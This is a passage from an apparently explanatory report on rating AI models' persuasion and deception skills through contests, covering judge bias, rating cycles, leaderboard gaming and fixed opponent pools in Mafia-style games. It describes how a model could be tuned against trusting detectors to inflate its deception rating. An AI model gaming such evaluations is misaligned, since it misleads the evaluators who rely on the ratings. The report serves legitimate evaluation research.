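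Comparing two persuaders on the same listener is easier when the listener is a model, because evaluators can reset it to its original opinion before the second conversation. A person would still be affected by the first. In *Persuade Me If You Can* (PMIYC), a method from Bozdag and colleagues, one model tries to persuade another. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapts this method. The two models exchange seven messages about a social or political claim, and the listener rates its support from 1 to 5 before and after. The score is the change in rating divided by the largest change possible in that direction. For example, a listener that moves from 2 to 4 has moved two of the three available points, for a score of 0.67.

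### Do contests and belief change give the same ranking?

No published study appears to have rated the same persuaders in a tournament and also measured how far they move people's beliefs. Dementaviciute and colleagues come closest. They ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models, but left out tournaments because a model's tournament result depends on which other models take part. Two of the nine tests do compare texts. In one, a judge compares a model's argument with a fixed one from GPT-4, and in the other, a scoring program compares a rewritten text with the original.

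The model rankings from the eight reliable tests were only weakly correlated. The average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Among the five most advanced models, which evaluators most need to compare, the average was 0.00 (−0.16 to 0.19).

The type of outcome doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Tests that measured the same kind of outcome, such as belief change, had an average correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.30 for tests that measured different kinds. The task may matter more. Results from the five tests of ordinary persuasion agreed fairly well (0.56), although these tests included both text comparisons and measures of change in a model listener's opinion. Results from the three manipulation tests didn't agree with those five or with one another. With so few tests, this pattern is only suggestive.

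Much of the agreement may reflect general ability. The adapted PMIYC test had a correlation of 0.90 with a score from two standard benchmarks of knowledge and instruction-following. Its correlation with a test of persuading a simulated person to eat less meat was 0.56, but this fell to −0.01 after the researchers controlled for general ability.

Refusals explain some of the disagreement, as they do for deception ratings. When asked to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs where it argued as asked, it persuaded the listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five ordinary persuasion tests, but in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests, where it mostly declined to try.

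Hackenburg and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether people who succeed in contests are also persuasive. Their elite debaters had succeeded in judged debates, and their selected laypeople had come through a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change listeners' opinions. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points (6.8 to 9.7) and the selected laypeople by 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7), both well above the 4.7 for random laypeople. Skill in judged debates therefore probably carries over to changing minds, although the debaters also had about eight hours of paid preparation and chose the issues. The study can't show whether the best debaters were also the best persuaders, because it found no measurable differences in effect among the 56 debaters.

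### Can a model stand in for a person?

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most large contests use models instead. Judging a debate is demanding. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) point out in *Debatable Intelligence* that a judge has to assess the strength and relevance of the arguments, the organisation of the speech, and its style and tone.

Dementaviciute and colleagues checked GPT-4o as a judge against 211 human verdicts on which of two arguments was more persuasive. It agreed with 77% of them. Its agreement after correcting for chance was 0.62, compared with 0.46 for the older GPT-4 Turbo on the same verdicts. This is reasonable for a subjective judgment, but the errors affect ratings. Suppose people prefer one model to another in 76% of comparisons, a lead of 200 rating points, and the judge reverses 23% of verdicts at random. The recorded win rate would fall to 64%, and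 the lead would halve to 100 points.

Random errors shrink the gaps between models but leave the order intact if there are enough comparisons. A consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for models from the judge's own developer, can change the order, and extra comparisons won't correct it. A judge may also rate A above B, B above C and C above A. A second judge helps reveal such problems. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a Claude model as the judge, two rankings barely changed (correlations of at least 0.97), but a third changed noticeably (0.73). Both judges could still share a bias that people don't have.

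People also disagree with one another about what is persuasive. In Robinson and colleagues' study, individual readers agreed only slightly about which speaker was more persuasive (0.19, where 0 is chance). Yet left-leaning and right-leaning readers produced almost the same overall ranking, as did men and women. Averaging the verdicts of many inconsistent judges can therefore give a stable result. An evaluator who replaces people with a model should check whether the model reproduces their overall ranking as well as their individual verdicts.

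Replacing a human listener with a model assumes more than replacing a human judge, because a judge only reports an impression, while a listener has to respond to persuasion as a person would. Dementaviciute and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the listener in seven of their nine tests. In two tests they also tried a Claude model, which gave similar rankings (0.77 and 0.83), but this compares one model with another rather than with people. They note that a listener that is too easily persuaded can also hide differences between strong persuaders.

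### Do chatbot leaderboards already reward persuasion?

On Chatbot Arena, voters often can't check whether an answer is correct, so they may choose the more convincing one. If so, a model already ranks higher for being persuasive, and developers who train models to win votes are also training them to persuade.

There is good evidence that people have trouble telling convincing answers from correct ones. In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener felt the persuader had made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A voter in the same position could easily vote for an answer that is confident and detailed but wrong.

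*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) found that rankings from debates judged by a model were generally consistent with Chatbot Arena's. This could mean that Arena voters reward persuasive argument, but it could equally mean that better models do better at everything, including debating. A rise in leaderboard scores could likewise come from better reasoning, more persuasive writing or a change in the leaderboard's methods.

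Users may also vote for a chatbot that agrees with them over one that argues against their views, even if only the second changes their minds. Many prompts, such as requests for code or a translation, involve no opinion to change. Leaderboards probably reward some of the skills that make a model persuasive, especially clear and confident writing, but researchers can't tell how much from the ratings alone. To find out, they could train one copy of a model to win votes, leave another unchanged, and compare how far each moves people's beliefs towards true and false claims.

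## What if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A?

Ratings can't represent intransitivity, a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a milder failure, the order is consistent, but A's lead over C is much larger or smaller than the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. Both problems are plausible in deception and persuasion, where a bluff that fools a trusting opponent may put a suspicious one on guard.

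### What the ratings get wrong

Suppose three models form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. Every model wins half its games overall, so all three get the same rating, and the ratings predict a 50% win rate for every pairing. Playing more games doesn't correct this, because the error comes from the formula and not from chance.

Suppose A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, so each leads the next by 100 points. A should then beat C 76% of the time. The table shows what happens if A actually wins 55% or 95% of those games, when each pair plays the same number of games.

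| Case | A beats B: actual (predicted) | B beats C: actual (predicted) | A beats C: actual (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 70% (50%) | 70% (50%) | 30% (50%) |
| A–C gap too small | 64% (56%) | 64% (56%) | 55% (63%) |
| A–C gap too large | 64% (72%) | 64% (72%) | 95% (87%) |

In the last two cases the ratings still put the models in the right order. But Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that gaps that don't add up can reverse the order. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the only model that beats each of the others more often than not, but B wins more games in total. The fitted ratings put B about 77 points ahead of A and predict that B will win 61% of its games against A, when it actually wins 45%.

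According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), human judges could produce this pattern even if the majority picks the better option in every comparison. If A's advantage over both rivals is hard to notice and B's advantage over C is obvious, A will win narrowly while B beats C by a wide margin. This is a particular concern for persuasion and deception, where the most skilful work may be the hardest to notice.

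### How to detect a bad fit

The simplest check is to compare each pair's actual win rate with the predicted one. With 100 games in a pairing, chance can easily move a win rate by ten percentage points. The 20-point errors in the cycle would therefore stand out, but an 8-point error on a win rate near 60% might not. If 20 models all play each other, about ten of the 190 pairings should fall outside their 95% margins by chance, but thirty would be strong evidence that the ratings fit the results badly.

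Analysts can also count cycles. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) divides the number of three-way cycles by the number of possible groups of three. If a coin toss decided every pairing, a quarter of the groups would form cycles, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cyclic. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), the statisticians Kendall and Smith used such counts to test a judge's reliability. However, a 51% win rate counts as much as a 90% one, so closely matched models will often form cycles by luck. The count also misses win rates that are inconsistent in size but don't form a cycle.

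Ties can inflate counts of transitivity violations. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts both cycles and cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A beats C. These cases can still fit a rating, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties drive 85–90% of transitivity violations.

A third check is to add up the leads around every group of three. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that ratings can reproduce a set of win rates only if every such total is zero. In the 70% cycle, A leads B, B leads C and C leads A by 147 points each, so the total is about 440.

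The same method splits any complete set of results into a rating part and a cyclic part. Each model's rating is its average lead over all the models, counting a lead of zero over itself. In the table's second case, A leads B by 100, B leads C by 100 and A leads C by 35. The ratings are therefore 45, 0 and −45, which account for leads of 45, 45 and 90. The cyclic part is the remaining 55-point lead for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. It makes up 43% of the total sum of squares even though A beats both of the others, so a large cyclic part doesn't prove that there is a cycle.

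Chance also adds to the cyclic part. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so their results can vary in 190 independent ways. Ratings account for only 19 of these, and the cyclic part accounts for the other 171. Random error spreads across all 190, so about 90% of it ends up in the cyclic part. To check whether the cyclic part is larger than chance would produce, analysts can simulate many tournaments from the fitted ratings, with the same number of games, and compare them with the real results.

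### Ratings with more than one number

Balduzzi and colleagues propose multidimensional Elo, or mElo, to represent cycles. In its simplest form, each competitor has a rating R and two extra numbers, x and y:

Lead of i over j = Ri − Rj + (xi × yj − yi × xj)

The term in brackets changes sign when i and j swap, so it helps one model as much as it hurts the other. If three models have equal ratings and their x and y values place them evenly around a circle, each leads the next by the same amount, as in rock-paper-scissors.

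The researchers tried this on eight Go programs: seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. Three of them formed a cycle, including one AlphaGo version that used a "value network", which judges positions, and another that used a "policy network", which suggests moves.

| Result | Actual | Elo prediction | mElo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
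| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

mElo predicted the right favourite in all three pairings, while Elo got two of them wrong. Some improvement was inevitable because mElo used three numbers per program to describe only 28 pairings.

Bertrand and colleagues offer a rating that is easier to interpret when there is a clear order. It gives each player a strength and a consistency, and multiplies the difference in strength by both players' consistencies. A highly consistent player nearly always beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Giving A the greatest strength but a low consistency fits the example in which Elo reversed A and B. The villager's detection score in Costa and Vicente's Mini-Mafia formula is a similar multiplier.

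Bertrand and colleagues tested their method by hiding 20% of the results and predicting them. Across a range of games, it predicted better than mElo while using fewer numbers per player, and its gains over Elo were largest in games known for cycles. On human data, they found a consistent order among strong online chess players once they used only pairings with more than 80 games. The strategy video game StarCraft II looked less orderly, even with more than 200 games per pairing.

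Rating each model with several numbers takes more games than using a single score, and it may not produce a single ranking. If the cyclic part is large, which model is the best deceiver depends on the opponent. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) models human preferences with a single score and a separate cyclic part, which at least shows how much the score leaves out.

### Are cycles rarer among the best players?

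Cycles would matter less for dangerous capabilities if they mostly involved mediocre players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that they do in most games people enjoy. They picture a game as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the variety of styles that beat one another as its width. Players of middling skill have many different weaknesses, so one style can exploit another. The weakest players lose to everyone, and the strongest have few weaknesses to exploit.

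The researchers created about 1,000 computer players per game by varying how far ahead they searched, and included some that tried to lose. They then sorted the players into levels, each containing the mix of styles needed to play well at that level. In games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and a small version of Go, the middle levels held the most players.

Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, was an exception. Better play required mixing more and more strategies, because an opponent can beat any division they can predict. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, a 2020 follow-up, also found that the number of cycles was strongly correlated with strength in a set of StarCraft II programs, unlike in the board game Hex.

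Deception may resemble Blotto more than chess, since a liar with a predictable style is easier to catch. Even if deception games are shaped like spinning tops, the best current model may only be the strongest of a group still in the wide middle, rather than near the tip.

### Judges that contradict themselves

In persuasion contests, cycles can come from the judge as well as the competitors. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two models judge answers from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' answers in pairs. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments contradicted each other in 4.0% of cases when the models were far apart in quality and in 8.5% when they were close. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23% however far apart they were, which is little better than chance.

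Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second, explains much of this. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it affected at least one comparison in more than 96% of the instructions. Xu and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the verdicts. For GPT-4-Turbo, this produced 17–44% fewer contradictions than choosing the order at random. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it could produce slightly more, because averaging two opposite verdicts often left a near-tie. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles where order made no difference, which the researchers attribute to shifting criteria when answers are similar in quality. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased contradictions.

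Other judges show similar rates. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found contradictions in 10.8% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but that is the share of answers in at least one cycle, and a few contradictions can put many answers in cycles.

Tripathi and colleagues also show how a judge's criteria can shift. They rewrote the losing answer in a pair to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, without changing its content. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers directly, but in 9% when it scored each answer separately. This is a flaw in an ordinary benchmark, but in a persuasion contest an assertive tone may be part of the skill, if it sways people as much as it sways the judge.

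Contradictions on single instructions mostly disappear when verdicts are averaged over many instructions. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models, though some win rates were inconsistent with each other. As a competitor, GPT-4-Turbo was level with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%, a difference of about 33 rating points.

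Small discrepancies like this can still disrupt a ranking that compares every model with the same opponent. When the researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as that opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. They then compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley-Terry ratings. With a correction for answer length, AlpacaEval's own ranking ordered 17 of the 190 pairs differently from Chatbot Arena, and the new ranking 13, a modest improvement. Comparing every pair averages over cycles without removing them, so the ratings still depend on which models are included.

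### Cycles in deception and persuasion

In a deception game with separate roles, deceivers never play each other, but which deceiver is stronger can depend on the detector. Suppose deceiver P wins 70% of its games against detector X and 40% against detector Y, while deceiver Q does the reverse. Both deceivers get the same rating, and so do both detectors, so the ratings predict that the deceiver will win 55% of the time in every pairing. But P is 218 points better than Q against X and 218 points worse against Y. Ratings can fit such a game only if the gap between any two deceivers is the same against every detector.

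Nobody seems to have published a test for such cycles among language models in a social deduction game. The data may already exist, because Engels and colleagues had each of their 14 models play the mafia against each model as the villagers in the game Mafia. Mirakhor's Among Us results would be harder to use, since most of the possible pairings are missing.

There is slightly more evidence on persuasion, but it is mixed. *Debate to Deceive* (2026) compared three rhetorical strategies and found that 87% of the pattern in the results was cyclic. With only three strategies, random results would give a share at least that high about 7% of the time. The finding is also about styles of argument rather than models, and a capable model might switch between styles to suit its opponent.

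*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), by contrast, reports almost perfectly transitive results from 11 models that debated the answers to exam questions. But the models ranged from the small Mistral 7B to the much stronger DeepSeek V3, and the stronger model in a pair typically won 70–90% of debates. Such large differences in ability would hide most cycles. Knowing the right answer also matters more in these debates than it would in a dispute about values.

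Most persuasion contests are too small to show whether such cycles occur. The 22 debaters in the study by Robinson and colleagues could form 231 pairs but held only 192 debates, fewer than one per pair. The rankings barely depended on readers' political leaning, which is some reassurance that different audiences would rank the debaters similarly, but differences in how much readers know about the subject might matter more.

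### When one number is good enough

A rating can be useful even when its assumptions are false. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley-Terry formula on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis, Scrabble and Chatbot Arena, and rejected it for all eight. Yet Elo often predicted the next result at least as well as more complex methods. On the Arena data, its average prediction error was 0.6607, compared with 0.6611 for a multidimensional version and 0.6619 for using each pair's past win rate. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.693.

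Tang and colleagues explain that complex methods need more games to estimate their extra numbers, and most players have too few. The Arena models averaged about 23,000 games each, so the likelier explanation for them is that the formula is only slightly wrong, and a test on 1.5 million votes can detect even a trivial error.

Xing measured the error using 15,001 Arena votes on 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the pattern in the results, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations without real cycles (p = 0.008). After a rough correction for chance, the loss of accuracy is equivalent to misjudging an even contest by about two percentage points. No individual cycle stood out, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half-wins (p = 0.06).

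Chatbot Arena averages over many kinds of prompts and voters, which tends to smooth out cycles. A deception game has one set of rules and perhaps a dozen models, so its results could contain more cycles. In such cases, a single rating per competitor can sometimes be too little to predict results well. For the collectible card game Hearthstone, with 27 types of deck and many games, the multidimensional method predicted better than Elo (0.6847 against 0.6898, where lower is better).

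Evaluators can run the same comparison on a deception tournament, but they should hold back whole pairings instead of random games, because predicting more games between models that have already met is easier than predicting how a deceiver will do against a new detector. If ratings predict the held-back pairings about as well as a multidimensional method does, one number per role is probably enough. Even then, ratings that are accurate on average can be badly wrong about a single pairing. Evaluators who need to know whether a new model can fool the detector a company relies on should run those games instead of inferring the result from ratings.

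## How much does a rating depend on the opponents?

If the rating formula describes the results perfectly, a model will get the same rating from any set of opponents, apart from chance, and the choice of opponents affects only how precise the rating is. If the formula fits badly, the model's rating will differ from one set of opponents to another, and playing more games won't remove the difference.

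Ratings are most precise when the opponents are close in strength, because the result of a lopsided game is usually predictable and adds little information. To reach the same precision as against an equal opponent, a model needs about three times as many games against an opponent 400 points weaker, and about 25 times as many against one 800 points weaker.

The games also have to link all the competitors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, explains that however you divide the competitors into two groups, each group needs at least one win against the other. Otherwise the results can't show how far apart the groups are. The researchers simulated 2,000 games between seven models whose true strengths they had set. When every pair could meet, the fitted ratings put the models in the right order. When only some pairs could meet, they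 put four of the seven in the wrong place. The simulated results followed the rating formula, so the errors came from weak links between the models, not from a formula that didn't fit the data.

### Three copies of one opponent

A bad fit has a different effect. Suppose an evaluator takes the earlier cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and all three get equal ratings. The evaluator then adds two exact copies of B, and all five models meet equally often. A and C now play most of their games against B and its copies, which A usually beats and C usually loses to. The Bradley-Terry fit puts A 57 points above the Bs and C 57 points below them. It predicts that A will beat C 66% of the time, but A actually wins 30% of their games.

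| Number of Bs in the pool | A's lead over B | A's lead over C | Predicted: A beats C | Actual: A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 57 | 113 | 66% | 30% |
| 10 | 109 | 218 | 78% | 30% |
| Very many | 147 | 294 | 84% | 30% |

Copying C instead would put B first, and copying A would put C first, so an evaluator could put any of the three on top. An uneven schedule can have the same effect without copies. If A and C each play B three times as often as they play each other, A again leads B by 57 points.

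In a deception game, the copies might be detectors. In the earlier example, deceivers P and Q had equal ratings because P won 70% of its games against detector X and 40% against detector Y, while Q did the reverse. If the pool instead has one Y and five fine-tuned versions of X that behave alike, P wins 65% of its games and Q wins 45%, so P's deception rating is 142 points higher. With five versions of Y and one X, Q would lead by the same amount.

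Such pools are easy to create by accident, because developers release models in families and many teams start from the same open model. In the *MINDGAMES* competition, four of the top five small-model teams built their agents on Qwen3-8B. These agents differed in training and software but may well have shared some weaknesses.

Evaluators can test for this by refitting the ratings with one family left out at a time. If a deceiver's rating changes by much more than its margin of error, it depends on that family. They can also give each of the five versions of X a fifth of the usual weight, so that they count as one detector. This makes the ratings of P and Q equal again, but somebody has to decide which models belong to the same family.

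Weighting each type of detector equally isn't always right. If nine out of ten companies rely on a detector like X, then P is the more dangerous model in practice, and a pool of mostly Xs represents the risk well. Evaluators should choose the weights based on the question they want to answer, not on which models were easiest to obtain.

### What developers learn from the average

A leaderboard's mix of prompts can distort ratings in the same way as its mix of opponents. If half the prompts test coding and a tenth test translation, a small gain in coding raises a model's average five times as much as an equal gain in translation.

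This incentive explains why models built to maximise their Elo ratings became more specialised in the simulation by Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The researchers described each prompt as a mixture of skills and each model as a list of abilities in those skills, so improving the most common skill raised a model's rating fastest. In another version, they also added a prompt with each new model, choosing from 64 candidates the one that best separated the existing models. Benchmark designers often choose questions this way, but here it made the models specialise even more. The models already differed most in the common skill, so the new prompts tested that skill again.

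The simulation is simple and the developers in it care only about their rating, so it shows that a pressure exists but not how strong it is in reality. There are signs of it in games, though. One team in the *MINDGAMES* competition found that its fine-tuned agents had overfitted to particular ways of dividing troops in Colonel Blotto. The organisers suspect that many of the trained agents had learned to exploit the opponents they met in training. A developer who tuned a model against a pool of trusting detectors could similarly raise its deception rating without making it much better at deceiving anyone else.

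Liu and colleagues also tested duplication on real answers. They took 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users and the answers of 17 models, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge every pair. Gemini 1.5 Pro itself ranked first, so they added copies of prompts on which it did badly. After 250 copies, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking. It stayed first under two alternative methods that the researchers propose, even with 500 copies. Gemini may have favoured its own answers, so the original ranking is weak evidence that it was the best model, but the comparison between the methods doesn't depend on whether it was.

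### Ratings that ignore copies

The alternative methods, called equilibrium ratings, treat the evaluation as a three-player game. One player picks a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model to answer it. The king or the rebel scores when its model gives the better answer. The prompt player scores when the two answers differ clearly in quality, so it gains nothing from a prompt that every model fails or every model answers well.

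A computer then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own. The choices are usually random mixtures, such as picking one model 60% of the time and another 40%. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by always picking that model while the other players kept their choices the same. Adding a copy of a prompt doesn't help the prompt player, who can only split the same probability between the copies. In the cycle of A, B and C, the Bs together get a third of the probability however many there are, and all three models' ratings stay equal.

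A game can have many equilibria, and they may give different ratings. Liu and colleagues choose among them with a measure of variety that counts copies as one. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid the choice by calculating the ratings directly:

1. Fill in a table with the result of every combination, for example each pair of models on each task.
2. Consider a shared plan that gives every combination a probability. For each model, work out how much a player would gain on average by ignoring the plan and always picking that model.
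3. Find the plan that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible. The models that prevent it from being any smaller get that value as their rating.
4. Keep those ratings fixed and repeat the calculation for the remaining models until each has a rating.

The tasks get ratings by the same procedure. No rating can be above zero, and the best models are closest to it. Several plans may be equally good, but they all lead to the same ratings. Adding an exact copy of a model, or a model whose results are a blend of other models' results, changes nothing because the plan already meets the condition it adds.

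The computation is manageable for small pools. Each repetition solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and there are at most as many repetitions as choices to rate. Liu and colleagues report that their own methods can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts on ordinary hardware, but that larger numbers would be difficult.

Collecting the data is the bigger burden. Liu and colleagues needed 544,000 judgments to compare every pair of 17 models eight times on each of 500 prompts. Chatbot Arena couldn't supply results for every model on every prompt, because it sends each prompt to only two models. Marris and colleagues therefore used LiveBench, a benchmark with scores for every model on 18 tasks. For a deception game, evaluators would need results for every deceiver against every detector. The Mafia experiments by Engels and colleagues provide these,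 but most large tournaments don't.

Deviation ratings are also harder to interpret. On LiveBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place because each was especially good at a different task. Marris and colleagues consider this a fair description of models with different strengths. They may be right, but the tie doesn't help an evaluator decide which model to restrict. Evaluators also can't convert the difference between two deviation ratings into a win probability, as they can with Elo ratings.

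Small changes in the data can also have large effects. Suppose two players in a simple contest each pick a model, and model C wins 45% of its games against A and 20% against B. If A beats B 51% of the time, both players always pick A at equilibrium, and C's rating depends only on its results against A. If B wins 51% instead, C's rating depends only on its much worse results against B. A two-point change in the win rate between A and B therefore lowers C's rating drastically, and telling 49% from 51% reliably would take about 10,000 games.

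A rating method that ignores copies can still depend on which opponents are in the pool. Marris and colleagues tried their method on many mixtures of rock, paper and scissors. The three strategies tied both when the population was balanced and when it consisted mostly of near-paper players. A plain average put rock first in one case and scissors in the other. But when no strategy relied mainly on scissors, the cycle disappeared and paper had the advantage. Likewise, if a deception pool contains no suspicious detectors, no rating method will reveal a model's weakness against them. Near-copies are a smaller problem. Liu and colleagues can't guarantee that near-copies leave the ratings unchanged, but the rankings shifted only gradually in their tests.

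### Choosing what to enter and whom to play

When evaluators run their own contests, they choose the pool of opponents. On a public leaderboard, developers also decide which models to enter, and the organisers decide which models meet. Singh and colleagues studied two million Chatbot Arena contests involving 243 models and found that a few companies had tested many versions in private and published only the scores they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4 in 2025, which they identified by asking the anonymous models who had made them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models on the leaderboard.

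Publishing the best of several scores inflates a rating even if all the versions of the model are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. Cohere tried this on a small scale by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the margins of error of these two scores overlap. A gap of 17 points is within ordinary luck when the uncertainty is about 20 points either way. But a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that luck. The size of the benefit matters more, and the critics' evidence for it is weaker. The gain in their simulation is about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for 10 versions in another.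 As LMArena points out, the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in.

New votes remove only the part of the gain that came from luck. If a developer has found a version that this leaderboard's voters really do prefer, that advantage will last. Cohere entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that chance alone would produce only about one time in thirty. LMArena sees helping developers find their best model as part of the leaderboard's job. But the best version for one pool of voters may not be the best elsewhere. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a test made from Arena prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test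 fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replies that the first test uses a model as the judge and only 500 fixed prompts, so the gain on the live leaderboard could be quite different.

Organisers can also affect ratings by choosing how often each model competes. On their busiest days, some OpenAI and Google models took part in up to 34% of all contests, while models from the smaller company Reka never exceeded 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. If the rating model fits the results well, this only makes the favoured models' scores more precise. Xing estimates that the cyclic part of the Arena results is small, which suggests that the effect on ratings there is modest, but the same schedule could distort the ratings more in a deception tournament.

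Removing models can also change the ratings of those that remain. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, they retired one model halfway through, just as the second kind of task was becoming more common. The final order of the models changed because the retired model's old results still counted and it wasn't compared with the others under the new conditions.

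Some of the rules have since become stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several versions and receive the results privately, but it marks a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The version dated April 30, 2026 also requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they intend to release. Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if the two differ, or if the model isn't public within two weeks of its score. These rules address luck and substituted models, but they don't require developers to publish the scores of the versions they abandoned, which was the critics' main demand.

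Players who can influence their own schedule can gain rating points by seeking out weak opponents. Each win earns very little, but the points add up if the opponent loses more often than the ratings predict. Suppose an agent's results against strong opponents put it 400 points above a weak one, which should then win 9% of their games. If the weak opponent actually wins only 1%, playing it repeatedly will push the agent's lead towards 800 points. This happened in the first stage of the *MINDGAMES* competition, where agents collected wins against weak agents that the organisers had left permanently online. For the final stage, the organisers fixed these opponents' ratings, matched participants mainly with one another and required more games from each.

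### Freezing the pool

The MINDGAMES organisers released MG-Ref, a frozen pool of low-error opponents, to rate agents that enter after the competition. The pool is made up of leading small-model agents. Secret Mafia has four of them, with TrueSkill ratings of 27.2, 23.8, 18.4 and 12.5. A new agent starts at the usual 25, and only its own rating changes as it plays, so it can't affect the next new agent's score.

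The schedule is fixed as well. Every new agent plays 198 games, 96 of them Secret Mafia. Secret Mafia needs six players, but there are only the new agent and four reference agents, so one reference agent appears twice. Each reference agent takes a turn as the duplicate, and the new agent plays from each of the six seats equally often. A shuffle with preset random numbers assigns roles in the game's normal proportions, so every new agent gets the same sequence of seats and roles. The results include the TrueSkill rating, win rates for each role, total reward and the number of games with errors.

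Freezing the pool makes the ratings comparable even if the formula fits badly, because all the new agents face the same opponents in the same roles. But a deceiver that happens to be well suited to deceiving these four agents will rate higher than an equally good one that isn't, and this bias will remain because new agents don't join the pool. Developers can also download the pool and train against it. Because it was built from models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, beating it shows little about whether a model could deceive a much more capable one. The pool can also become too easy, as any fixed test can.

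The organisers describe the Secret Mafia rating as a local estimate. They recommend more than 15 active agents for stable ratings, and this pool has five, including the newcomer. The rating is also an imprecise measure of deception. A new agent plays as Mafia in about a third of its 96 games, so its win rate in that role is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. To measure deception well, an evaluator would need to run many more games with the agent in that role, and preferably add detectors from other model families.

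Evaluators could keep some opponents secret to make training against them harder, then compare each model's rating against the public opponents with its rating against the secret ones. If the two groups are otherwise similar, a model that rates much higher against the public opponents has probably adapted to them.

### What to report about the pool

A deception or persuasion rating should come with a list of the opponents used to produce it. The list should give the exact version of each model, its prompts and software, and which models share a developer or a base model. For persuasion tests, it should also include the listeners and judges, because replacing them can change the ratings just as replacing an opponent can.

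Evaluators should also publish how many games were played in each pairing and role, and how they chose the pairings. If developers could withdraw a model after seeing its results, readers need to know how many versions each developer tested. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting each company to about three private versions at a time and publishing all their scores.

If the pool of opponents is frozen, the report should give the date of the freeze and the opponents' fixed ratings, with their uncertainty. If the pool changes, the report should list every addition, removal and change in scoring. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* is a useful example to follow. Its entry for October 12, 2026, notes that a language model now decides whether an agent's failed command was the agent's own mistake, replacing a set of simple rules.

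The full table of wins and losses for each pairing is the most useful thing to publish, because anyone who thinks the pool contains too many detectors of one kind can then give those detectors less weight and recalculate the ratings.

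## Can ratings be compared across years?

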